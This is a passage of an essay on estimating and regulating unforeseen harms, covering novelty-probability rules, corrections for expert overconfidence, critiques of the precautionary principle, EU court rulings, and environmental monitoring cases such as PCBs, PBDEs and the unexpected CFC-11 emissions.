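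The estimate is reliable only if the incidents occur independently and their source does not change, so a factory that replaces its machines has to start the count again. Someone must also have noticed and recorded the incidents. No safety office in the 1950s would have recorded the cancers caused by DES, because they appeared in the next generation.

The estimate also depends on how finely the office sorts its reports. If it splits "fire" into electrical, solvent and dust fires, and does the same for everything else, 200 types might have one incident each. The estimate then rises to 20 per cent, although the factory is no more dangerous. And the method cannot produce an estimate for the first product of its kind, because there are no incidents to count.

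Schipper discusses a family of rules that also work when data are scarce, at the cost of relying more on personal judgement. After T events of k different types, the probability that the next is new is:

(α × k + θ) ÷ (T + θ)

The number θ (theta) reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the start, and α (alpha), which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how much each past novelty raises the expectation of more. In the oldest version, which Schipper traces to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1838, α is 0 and θ is 1. After 1,000 incidents, this version gives a probability of 1 in 1,001, or 0.1 per cent, that the next incident will be of a new type. If the 1,000 incidents were of 80 types, someone who chose 0.3 for α and 6 for θ would get 30 ÷ 1,006, or 3 per cent. That person would expect new types of incident about thirty times as often as someone using De Morgan's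 values, though both have consistent beliefs about the same record.

These rules, like Good's method, assume that the order of events carries no information. A novelty followed by a repeat must be as likely as a repeat followed by a novelty. This is reasonable for a naturalist emptying the same trap every night, but much less reasonable for an industry that has just begun to use a new class of chemicals, because a run of novelties at the end of that record should worry an official.

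### Allowing for experts' past mistakes

In 1994 the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter proposed a correction for experts' overconfidence. He compared old physics measurements and old projections of population and energy use with more accurate values that came later. The later values fell far outside the stated error ranges much more often than a bell curve would predict, so he suggested widening new ranges based on how accurate the old ones had proved.

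Suppose forecasters have given many ranges that they believed were 95 per cent certain to contain the truth, but only 70 per cent of the ranges did. On a bell curve, a 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the middle, and a 70 per cent range extends 1.04. The forecasters should make their ranges about 1.9 times as wide, so a forecast of 80 to 120 becomes roughly 62 to 138. Shlyakhter went further and replaced the bell curve with one on which extreme errors are more common.

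The ozone forecasts show why this correction is worth making. The US National Academy of Sciences' ranges from 1982 and 1984 do not overlap, so at least one was too narrow. But the correction works only if experts have a record in the same kind of forecasting and have not since become better or worse at it. It also adds no outcomes to the list, so it cannot reveal a harm that nobody has listed.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

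An estimate of one in a billion invites a different question, namely whether anyone can be that sure of the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Writing X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, they use a standard formula:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

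Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw. The overall probability then depends on how likely the disaster is if the argument is flawed. If that probability is also one in a thousand, the flawed case contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

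The total depends mostly on that further number. If it were one in ten, the total would be about one in 10,000, and if it were one in a million, the total would be two in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that this number is usually the hardest to estimate, but argue that even crude figures are enough to show when a tiny probability should not be trusted.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In 1954 American physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out heat from radioactivity,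 which nobody had yet discovered. Kelvin's error came from ignorance of a mechanism, and "not A" covers such errors without anyone having to describe them.

The main test case was fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, perhaps by making a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that certain that their sums are right. An earlier safety study, for a collider in New York State, had put one of the dangers at less than two in a billion a year. Its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. The study did contain a flaw, which two researchers pointed out after the collider had run for five years. It had treated the Earth's survival of cosmic rays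 as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

This episode shows that experts miss serious mistakes, and Ord and colleagues treat it as support for their view. But when the two researchers redid the estimate, they got a lower figure, less than one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion, so the probability of disaster given a flaw may often be very small.

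The correction makes little difference to ordinary risks. If a report puts the chance of an accident at 10 per cent, a small doubt about its reasoning might move that to 10.001 per cent. The correction is also not a reason to avoid all action. Dropping a pencil has some minute chance of ending the world in a way nobody has imagined, but so does holding on to it. Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. If two such arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. That calculation fails if they rest on the same mistaken theory.

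Ord and colleagues can correct the probability of an event X only if somebody has already named X, which is the most important restriction when dealing with ignorance. They can correct a probability for the destruction of the Earth because people had already worried about it.

### Learning of a new possibility

Probability theory normally describes people who rule possibilities out as they learn. When somebody thinks of a new one, the list grows, and the ordinary rule for updating has no place for it. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. When a new possibility appears, it takes some probability from the old ones, but their relative sizes stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the condition for any two old events, E and F:

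new P(E) ÷ new P(F) = old P(E) ÷ old P(F)

Suppose a vet has considered only two explanations, giving infection a probability of 60 per cent and poor feed 40 per cent. A chemist then suggests that something from the river has contaminated the pasture, and the vet gives that explanation 20 per cent. The vet splits the remaining 80 per cent between the first two in the same three-to-two ratio as before, so infection falls to 48 per cent and poor feed to 32 per cent.

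Under this rule, the vet does not have to rethink everything whenever someone has an idea, but the rule does not provide the 20 per cent figure for novelty. Schipper shows that De Morgan's rule and the wider family with α and θ all obey reverse Bayesianism. These rules do provide such a figure, but only where similar events keep recurring. Karni and Vierø's later version of reverse Bayesianism also covers people who expect to become aware of something new.

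The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that the old proportions should sometimes change. In the vet's case, suppose the chemist adds that the contaminant would weaken a calf's resistance to disease. Contamination and infection would then tend to occur together, making infection more likely compared with poor feed, so the three-to-two ratio would no longer be right. Reverse Bayesianism works only when the new possibility doesn't affect how likely the old ones are compared with each other, and a newly discovered mechanism often does affect this.

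New ideas also tend to come with evidence. If the chemist had found the breakdown product in the calves' blood, the vet would have learned of a possibility and had evidence for it at the same time. *Unforeseen Evidence* handles this in two steps, first adding the new possibility to the list and then updating on the evidence as usual. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the evidence rules nothing out. The method applies only after somebody has thought of the possibility.

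### Expecting a surprise without knowing what it is

An official in 1930 could still have estimated the chance that the new coolants would cause some harm that was not on the list. Suppose records had shown that 6 of 200 widely used chemicals had later caused a kind of harm nobody had imagined. That suggests a probability of about 3 per cent for the next chemical. The true figure would probably be higher, because some of the 200 would not have been in use long enough for their harms to appear, and nobody would yet have traced other harms to their cause.

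To use this 3 per cent in the risk assessor's formula, the official would also need to estimate the size of the harm. Suppose five of the six earlier surprises cost $1 million each and the sixth cost $1 billion. The average is about $168 million, but it would have been $1 million if the sixth had not yet been discovered. When rare disasters cause most of the damage, a short record is a poor guide to the size of the next surprise, even if it gives a fair idea of how often surprises occur.

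Stirling is therefore right that nobody could have calculated the risk of ozone loss before 1974, but wrong if this means that probability is useless under ignorance. A 3 per cent probability of harm that nobody has listed is a reason to set aside money for investigating whatever turns up, although it would not have led anyone to measure chlorine in the stratosphere.

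## Can precaution guide a decision when the harm is unknown?

Every option a regulator can choose, including a ban, may have effects that nobody has thought of. Factories that cannot buy a new solvent will keep using an old one or switch to something else, which may have unforeseen effects of its own. If unknown harm can follow from any choice, ignorance seems to give no reason to prefer one choice to another.

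Suppose Solvent K costs 1,000 working days a year in known harm, and the older fluid it would replace costs 1,500. Let u be the unlisted harm that the regulator expects from either fluid. The difference between them is:

(1,000 + u) − (1,500 + u) = −500

The unknown harm, u, cancels out, so Solvent K remains the better choice by 500 days, however large u is. To justify a ban, the regulator needs a reason to expect at least 500 days more unlisted harm from Solvent K than from the older fluid. Solvent K's persistence might be such a reason, and so might its novelty, because people have had decades to notice what the older fluid does.

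The calculation assumes that u is the same for both fluids, which is different from having no idea which fluid has the larger u. *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), says that effects experts can name but cannot quantify could change the result by any amount in either direction, "which makes it questionable whether any conclusion can be drawn". If officials reasoned this way about unknown effects too, they could never conclude anything, because every option has them. Treating u as equal is a sensible default, but evidence about the options can overturn it.

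The American government faced this question in 1976, when a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The strain resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine gave roughly 1 in 100,000 of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and some died.

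One government adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until the flu began to spread. He named no particular side effect, but thought people should always be careful about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. Precaution was therefore a reason both to vaccinate, because of the flu, and to wait, because the vaccine might cause unknown harm. Waiting was also risky, since in 1957 a flu epidemic had arrived before most of the vaccine reached anyone.

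### Paralysis and inconsistency

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that if precaution means avoiding any step that might do serious harm, it forbids both vaccinating and waiting. It forbids nuclear power because a reactor may melt down, but also forbids giving it up because countries may then burn more coal. Sunstein called this strong version of the principle paralysing. He argued that people who think it tells them what to do are overlooking some of the dangers, often the familiar ones or those of doing without a new product. He did not object to weak versions like the Rio Declaration's, which say only that governments need not wait for proof before acting.

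In *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, the philosopher Martin Peterson (2007) argues that the principle is either too vague to guide anyone or inconsistent with rational choice. He complains that its supporters talk about a core idea and put off writing a precise rule. He therefore writes a minimal one for them: if two acts could have equally bad fatal outcomes, a decision-maker should choose the act less likely to have one.

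Peterson shows that this rule is inconsistent with three standard conditions taken together. The first two are that people can rank all their options consistently, and that they prefer an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better. The third, the Archimedean condition, creates the conflict. It requires that if an option's milder outcomes get worse, some reduction in its risk of death would exactly make up for that.

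For example, pill A kills 2 users in a million and gives the rest a headache. Pill B kills fewer, but gives the rest a month of fever. Under the Archimedean condition, there is some lower death rate for pill B at which the two pills are equally good. Under Peterson's precaution rule, they can never be equally good, because the pill that kills fewer people is always better, even if the difference is one death in a billion. The two conditions can't both hold, and Peterson rejects the precaution rule.

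This is a good argument against anyone who would accept any amount of illness to avoid the slightest extra risk of death. But the Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures, and the European Environment Agency's definition requires weighing the pros and cons of acting. Peterson can reply that these versions are the vague ones. His theorem also has little bearing on ignorance, because the precaution rule applies only when somebody can say which act is more likely to be fatal.

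Peterson's main example suggests a better use for precaution. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill soon after receiving TGN1412, a new anti-inflammatory antibody. British regulators concluded that the drug had acted in the body in an unprecedented way. Peterson argues that precaution would forbid most such trials, which would be absurd because there is no other way to learn whether a drug is safe. But he also reports that independent researchers thought the staff should have treated one volunteer and waited before treating the next.

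If they had staggered the doses, probably one person would have fallen ill instead of six, and nobody would have needed to predict the reaction. The European Medicines Agency recommended staggered dosing in 2007, and trials of new drugs continued. The symmetry objection is weak here because a day's wait between volunteers is a small burden and is unlikely to have grave unknown effects.

### Appraising the options

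Stirling (2015) agrees that precaution does not dictate a choice. In *Looking to the Future of Food Governance*, slides for an EFSA conference, he calls it "a key to a process" rather than a decision rule. He also applies it to all options, so officials have to examine a ban as closely as the product. This answers Sunstein, because examining every option closely does not forbid any of them. But it concedes a good deal to Peterson, because an official who has appraised five options still has to pick one, and precaution in Stirling's sense does not determine which.

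Precaution does change what officials examine. Stirling complains that regulators usually ask whether a product is safe enough, or no worse than the least safe product already on sale. He wants them to compare it with the alternatives. With Solvent K, that would mean asking whether factories could clean their parts with hot water, whose effects people have had much longer to notice. The 1976 memorandum that recommended mass vaccination listed four courses of action, none of which was storing the vaccine. A wider appraisal would at least have put that option in front of the president.

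Wider appraisals take longer, though. If a new medicine would save 500 lives a year, six more months of comparison would mean about 250 deaths that the medicine could have prevented. Anyone who applies precaution to all options therefore has to assess delay as an option too.

### Plural and conditional advice

Stirling calls for humility from experts. In *Keep it complex* (2010), an article in *Nature*, he says this means giving advice that is plural, setting out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence, and conditional, stating the assumptions behind each one.

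Take the measure that would prevent any liver cancers from Solvent K at a cost of 2,000 working days a year. Instead of negotiating a single estimate, the experts could give the total yearly cost in working days under each assumption about low doses:

| | Low doses are harmless | Cancer rises in proportion to dose | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopt the measure** | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
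| **Do not adopt it** | 1,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |

Regret is the difference between the result and what the better choice would have given. A minister who wants to limit the worst case would adopt the measure, and so would one who wants to keep the largest regret small. A minister who hopes for the best possible result would not. The table shows that the decision depends on the minister's attitude, which a single estimate would hide. However, the table has no column for the stunted calves, because none of the experts had thought of them.

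Stirling's main evidence against single answers is the 63 electricity studies, which together could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who saw only one of them would have thought the ranking was settled. But the full range of results overstates the doubt about a particular decision, because the studies differ in method and an adviser who knows which power station the minister is considering can exclude some of them.

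Multicriteria mapping is one way to produce plural advice. Each participant chooses criteria for judging a set of options, scores every option on each criterion and weights the criteria. An option's overall score is the weighted average of its scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two advisers both give a genetically modified (GM) crop 80 for yield and 40 for wildlife, and an organic crop 50 for yield and 90 for wildlife. The first adviser puts 80 per cent of the weight on yield and the rest on wildlife, so the GM crop scores 72 overall and the organic crop 58. The second puts 70 per cent on wildlife and the rest on yield, so the GM crop scores 52 and the organic crop 78. The advisers recommend different crops only because they weight yield and wildlife differently.

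Stirling and colleagues used the method in 1999, with funding from the food company Unilever, to study leading advisers' views on GM crops. Twelve people compared organic, low-input and intensive farming with three ways of growing GM crops. Civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" for policy. But according to Stirling, the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, saw the results' value at once.

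The British government's 2003 science review of GM crops, on which Stirling sat, also reported disagreements and gaps in knowledge. The panel said its review gave neither a red nor a green light. Stirling says that supporters and critics of GM crops worked together better because neither side had to win. The minutes also record covert attempts to damage Stirling's career. In 2004 the government was still able to decide: it agreed in principle to let one GM maize be grown and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, mainly because of field trials on their effects on wildlife.

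These are one participant's recollections, and nobody has compared the decisions that follow plural advice with those that follow a consensus report. Stirling's other model, the Bank of England's committee on interest rates, publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons. But those members set the rate themselves and can change it at their next meeting, whereas a chemical is hard to remove once it is in a river.

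Plural advice helps against an unknown harm only if somebody outside the consensus has already thought of that harm. Such advice might have exposed the Southwood committee's decision not to propose a ban on cattle brains in food. Stirling says that dissenting voices first raised the harms from CFCs and BSE as "early warnings", but for CFCs there was no dissenter to consult before 1974.

### How strong must the evidence be?

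Peterson rejects precaution as a rule for decisions but accepts it as a rule for beliefs. Scientists usually try hardest to avoid false alarms, because others will build on their mistakes. He thinks risk assessors should worry more about missing a real danger. Read and O'Riordan defend the same preference in *The precautionary principle under fire*.

Peterson says it would then be rational to believe that a new drug is dangerous until science shows it to be safe. A page later he rejects the same presumption for GM food, because people who already think it safe need a reason to change their minds. It is hard to see how both can be right. Officials can avoid the problem by keeping their estimate honest and varying how much evidence they require before they act. If a measure costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, it is worth taking when the probability p that the harm is real satisfies:

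p > C ÷ H

A measure that costs $10 million and might prevent $200 million of harm is worth its expected cost only if the probability of preventing that harm is above 5 per cent. If the possible harm were only $20 million, the probability would have to be above 50 per cent.

The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made the same point without a formula in 1965. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence" and replace a suspect oil in a workplace on fair evidence. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or a fuel they liked. The European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons* volume turns this idea into a scale:

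| Strength of evidence | Where people use it |
|---|---|
| Very strong, 90–99% | Most criminal trials |
| Strong, 65–90% | Trade restrictions to protect health under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
| Moderate, 33–65% | Many civil trials, "reasonable grounds for concern" in EU policy |
| Weak, 10–33% | Provisional trade restrictions under WTO rules |
| Very weak, 1–10% | Household fire insurance |

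Under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, officials could restrict a substance on scientific suspicion alone, but its manufacturer had to show beyond reasonable doubt that it was safe.

The percentages make the scale look more exact than it is. A 20 per cent chance of an epidemic would surely be reasonable grounds for concern, although the table sets the minimum at 33 per cent. Householders insure against fires whose yearly probability is well below 1 per cent, because the premium is tiny compared with the price of a house. The formula explains both cases better than a fixed scale. But the formula and the scale both need a named harm, since nobody can collect even weak evidence for a harm that nobody has described.

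### The 88 alleged false alarms

A low standard of proof should produce more false alarms, and critics say that precaution has produced many. Hansen and Tickner's chapter draws on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist.

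About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, for instance, had damaged spruce and fir forests high in the mountains of the eastern United States. In another third, including mobile phones, scientists had not settled the question. In most of the others, no regulator had acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or action against one risk had created another. Only four cases met both conditions:

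- the vaccination campaign of 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food
- extra planting of maize in 1971 against a blight that did not return

Four out of 88, or less than 5 per cent, can't be read as the error rate of precaution because the 88 are complaints, not a sample of precautionary measures. The test for a false alarm is also very hard to pass. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer. If every unsettled case proved harmless, there could be up to 33 false alarms, or 38 per cent, but the number could be lower because regulators had not acted in all of those cases.

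In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticises the coding of the "real" risks as well. He says that the researchers counted highly uncertain dangers as real, sometimes only because nobody knew a safe threshold or because regulators had made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. If so, some false alarms may have been misclassified as real risks.

The definition also excludes scares that did damage without any regulatory action. After a small study in 1998 wrongly suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, vaccination rates in Britain fell even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The analysis gives good reason to distrust the critics' list, but Hansen and colleagues go too far in concluding that worries about false alarms are no reasonable argument against precaution. Since all 88 cases involved a danger that someone had named,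 they don't show how precaution would perform against unnamed harm.

### Probabilities at the European Food Safety Authority

EFSA, which advises the European Union on food safety, wants uncertainty expressed in numbers, while Stirling prefers a range of interpretations. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) tell EFSA's experts to always try to express uncertainty as a probability. Like de Finetti, they treat probabilities as beliefs, so experts can in principle give a probability for any well-defined question. They prefer numbers partly because different readers take words such as "unlikely" to mean different things.

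Experts who cannot quantify a doubt must list it beside their numerical estimate and state what they have assumed about it. They may not call it "minor" or "negligible", because anyone who knows enough to say that could give a rough number. By the same reasoning, a regulator who does not know what effects two fluids might have should not claim that those effects cancel out.

In practice, EFSA's advice can look much like the kind Stirling recommends. Its 2008 advice on melamine, an industrial chemical, was conditional. EFSA reported that people could exceed the safe daily intake in a high-exposure scenario, but that it did not know whether this scenario could occur in Europe. EFSA also publishes minority opinions, and its guidance does not treat agreement as a reason to settle on a midpoint between differing views. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*,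 Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) discuss Stirling's matrix. They accept that a single assessment can involve all four states, but say that consulting the public about values is outside EFSA's remit.

The figures also exclude unknown unknowns. According to the guidance, experts can neither quantify nor describe them, and need not mention them in each report because they affect every assessment. It says decision-makers should remember this and "might treat novel issues differently from those with a long history of scientific research".

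An expert judgement that a product is safe gives decision-makers too little help if it leaves out harms that nobody has thought of. Suppose EFSA's experts are 95 per cent sure that a new sweetener is safe, and equally sure about one that people have eaten for a century. The figures are the same, but the new sweetener is more likely to have an unforeseen effect. The experts know better than a minister how new the substance is and which organs and ages the tests left out, and they could report this. They could also use a good record of past surprises to estimate a rough rate for all unknown unknowns together.

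### What the courts allow

In 1998, the European Court of Justice upheld the EU's ban on British beef exports, which British farmers had challenged. The court ruled that where there is uncertainty about "the existence or extent of risks to human health", EU institutions may act "without having to wait until the reality and seriousness of those risks" are clear. The judges did not require proof that BSE infected people, but everyone in the case knew what the suspected danger was.

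A 2002 ruling made that limit explicit. Pfizer had challenged the EU's ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers used to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that it would breed bacteria resistant to related human medicines, though the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban because officials may depart from their advisers if they give scientific reasons of comparable quality. But the court also ruled that a precautionary measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk and needs support from the scientific data available at the time. The EU's general food law from the same year also requires officials to identify a possible harm before they take precautionary measures.

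Under the Pfizer test, officials could have restricted CFCs because of ozone from June 1974 but not in 1973. They could have acted on the danger of BSE to people as soon as vets recognised the disease. The test therefore excludes exactly the cases that Stirling calls ignorance. Some ethicists set a similar limit. In *The Idea of Precaution*, Rippe and Willemsen (2018) want developers to show that a feared serious harm is extremely improbable. But they observe that, in the everyday sense of precaution, nobody has a duty to guard against harm that no one has yet thought possible.

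The courts set this limit because a company can defend its antibiotic against a specific charge, such as that it breeds resistance, but not against the charge that something might be wrong with it. Without the limit, officials could also use precaution as an excuse to ban a foreign competitor's product.

Legislators have more freedom, because they can require companies to get permission before selling a whole class of products. Officials can then demand tests without any particular suspicion. The EU's chemicals law also allows officials to restrict substances without evidence of a specific harm if the substances are very persistent and build up strongly in living things. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited organisms fall under the EU's rules for GM organisms. The rules exempted older methods of causing mutations because of their long safety record, which the new methods lacked.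 In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to lift most of those rules for plants that conventional breeding could also have produced.

The Court of Justice also ruled in April 2024 that a national authority deciding on a pesticide must consider possible damage to the hormone system in the light of current scientific knowledge. An authority therefore cannot ignore a kind of harm just because the original approval did not cover it, but this duty applies only to kinds of harm that scientists have already discovered.

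International law leaves even less room for unknown harm. *Precautionary Principle in Adjudicating Uncertainties* (Gim, Ulibarri and Feldman, 2026) examines Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima plant into the Pacific. The International Atomic Energy Agency expects the effect to be minimal and finds that the release meets safety standards, which limit the concentration of radioactive substances. Gim and colleagues object that such limits cannot establish what the releases might do over decades. They add that WTO judges deal with scientific doubt by asking whether a government's risk assessment is good enough. They propose that international courts use precaution as a "gatekeeping" rule where ordinary risk assessment falls short. That could get courts to consider slow, cumulative damage, but a country bringing such a case would still have to say what the damage might be.

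## Can monitoring find a hazard that nobody is looking for?

European courts let officials restrict a product only once somebody has described the harm it might do, so someone has to notice the harm first. The second of the European Environment Agency's twelve lessons is to provide long-term monitoring, which means measuring the same thing in the same way for years so that a change stands out. But people have to choose what to measure, and they can't choose to measure a harm they don't know about. Chemists have nevertheless found unexpected pollutants in samples collected for other reasons.

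### The extra peaks in Jensen's samples

In the mid-1960s the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen was measuring the pesticide DDT in wildlife with a gas chromatograph, which sends a vaporised sample through a long tube. Different substances leave the tube at different times, and a detector at the end records a peak for each. Jensen's detector, the same kind that Lovelock later took to Antarctica, responds strongly to compounds containing chlorine. *Avoiding the Next Silent Spring* explains that before chemists had this instrument, campaigners against DDT had to argue mainly from visible damage to wildlife.

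Beside the DDT peaks were others that Jensen could not identify. Another pesticide was the obvious explanation, but he found the same peaks in museum eagle feathers from before farmers widely used chlorinated pesticides. A mass spectrometer, which weighs molecules, helped to settle the matter. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a mass of 35 and the rest a mass of 37, so a molecule containing chlorine produces a second peak two units heavier than the first. For a molecule with n chlorine atoms:

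height of second peak ÷ height of first peak ≈ 0.32 × n

A ratio of 1.6, for example, means five chlorine atoms. The unknown substances turned out to be PCBs, which manufacturers used as plasticisers and electrical insulators.

By December 1966 Jensen had found PCBs in about 200 pike from different parts of Sweden, in a dead eagle, and in hair from himself, his wife and their baby daughter, according to New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* (1966). Jensen concluded that the five-month-old baby had got the PCBs from her mother's milk. Sweden banned PCBs in 1973 except in sealed systems, and extended the ban to all new uses in 1978, according to *Spatio-temporal trends of PCBs in the Swedish freshwater environment 1981–2012*.

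Doctors already knew that PCBs made factory workers ill. Jensen discovered that they had spread through wildlife and into people who had never worked with them. He was persistent, since a chemist interested only in DDT could have ignored the extra peaks, but he was also lucky. PCBs come out of the tube at about the same time as DDT, and they contain chlorine, without which his detector would hardly have registered them. A search for one hazard is most likely to reveal others that resemble it.

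Jensen drew a similar lesson in 1972. He pointed out that people had discovered both PCBs and mercury in nature by accident, and he asked governments to pay for an "unbiased search for pollutants at an early stage by systematic analysis". *Revisiting old lessons from classic literature on persistent global pollutants* (Martin, 2021) quotes this passage and argues that governments had still not done so half a century later.

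### Frozen breast milk

Chemists in Stockholm had samples of breast milk going back to 1972, which they had used to follow PCBs and chlorinated pesticides. In the late 1990s they tested the old milk for PBDEs, a group of flame retardants that manufacturers added to foam and electronics. The concentration had risen from 0.07 nanograms per gram of milk fat in 1972 to 4.02 in 1997:

4.02 ÷ 0.07 = 57

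That is nearly six doublings in 25 years. Over roughly the same period, levels of the older chlorinated pollutants halved every 4 to 17 years. The finding reached the European press in 1999, and toxicologists compared PBDEs to PCBs, according to Science News (2001). The European Union banned two of the main commercial PBDE mixtures from 2004.

Chemists already knew that PBDEs were getting into living things before they analysed the frozen milk. They had reported the chemicals in Swedish fish in the early 1980s and in German breast milk in 1988. The archive let them see whether the concentration was rising or falling. If they had started sampling in 1997, they would have had to wait several more years to find out, because a single measurement cannot show a trend.

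The measurements show that women's exposure was rising, but not that anyone was ill. Because the chemists mixed milk from many women before testing it, the results are averages and cannot show how much the most exposed women had absorbed.

### Specimen banks and non-target screening

Staff at a specimen bank do deliberately what the Stockholm chemists did partly by luck. They collect the same kinds of tissue, eggs, blood or soil every year and freeze them for tests that nobody has thought of yet. Germany's national bank keeps its samples below −150 °C so that they hardly change. The Stockholm milk proved useful again when chemists tested samples from 1972 to 2016 for PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, and found that some of the older ones were declining while others were increasing.

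A specimen bank can preserve only what somebody collected and what survives in the freezer. A chemical that the body clears within hours may leave no trace. A frozen sample also does not show a chemical's later effects. Blood taken from a pregnant woman in 1950 might still contain DES, but testing it could not have revealed that her daughter would get cancer.

Most laboratories test only for chemicals on a list, by comparing each sample with a pure specimen of the chemical. In non-target screening, a mass spectrometer records every molecule it can detect, and chemists work out the likely formula of each from its exact mass. They can then compare the results with lists of the roughly 350,000 chemicals sold commercially. Martin's group was looking for fluorinated pollutants in polar bears when it found new classes of PCB breakdown products, more than fifty years after Jensen's discovery.

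This is closer to the unbiased search Jensen wanted, but it still misses some substances. Chemists discard some when they prepare a sample, and the instrument cannot detect molecules that do not pick up an electric charge. It may detect thousands of others, many of them without names, but their masses do not show which are dangerous. Better equipment would not have helped Lovelock, who had already measured CFC-11 but had not thought that it might destroy ozone.

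### The mystery of the CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing CFCs by 2010. After that, emissions of CFC-11 should have come mostly from old insulating foam and shrunk a little every year. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of the gas in the air fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before.

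A simple balance shows why this was suspicious:

yearly change in concentration = emissions − destruction

CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years on average, so about 1/57.5 of it breaks down each year. At a concentration of 230 parts per trillion (ppt), that is a loss of 4.0 ppt a year. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 the concentration fell by only 1.0 ppt a year, so emissions must have been adding about 3.0 ppt a year. The same calculation for 2002 to 2012 gives about 2.2 ppt a year. Using a fuller calculation, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002 to 2012 to 67,000 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2016.

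Changes in the winds could have produced part of the same pattern by slowing the destruction of the gas in the stratosphere, and Montzka and colleagues concluded from computer models that they might account for up to half of the apparent increase. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, as it would if somebody in the north were releasing more. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that was rich in CFC-11 had also begun to contain high levels of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to start leaking twice as fast within 15 years, which left unreported new production as the remaining explanation.

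Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how scientists found the source. Stations on Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan, record a spike whenever polluted air blows past, and the CFC-11 spikes had grown since 2013. The scientists used weather data to model where the air had been, and found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more between 2014 and 2017 than between 2008 and 2012, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Journalists and campaigners who visited the region also found evidence that companies were still making CFC-11 and using it in foam.

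The emissions then fell quickly. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) estimate that the region emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with 7,200 a year before the rise. They think the world has probably avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, although up to 112,000 extra tonnes of the gas may remain in products in the region and could still escape.

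Monitoring worked well here, but it did not uncover an unknown harm. The harm from CFC-11 was already known, and the stations were there to measure gases like it. The surprise was that somebody was still making it. The investigators also needed luck. Dialogue Earth reports that they could not have traced the factories if these had been a few hundred kilometres farther west or south. The investigation might also have started earlier, since forecasters had expected the concentration to fall 1.5 to 2 times faster after 2002 as production ended, and for a decade nobody could explain why it did not.

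### How many people does it take to notice a doubling?

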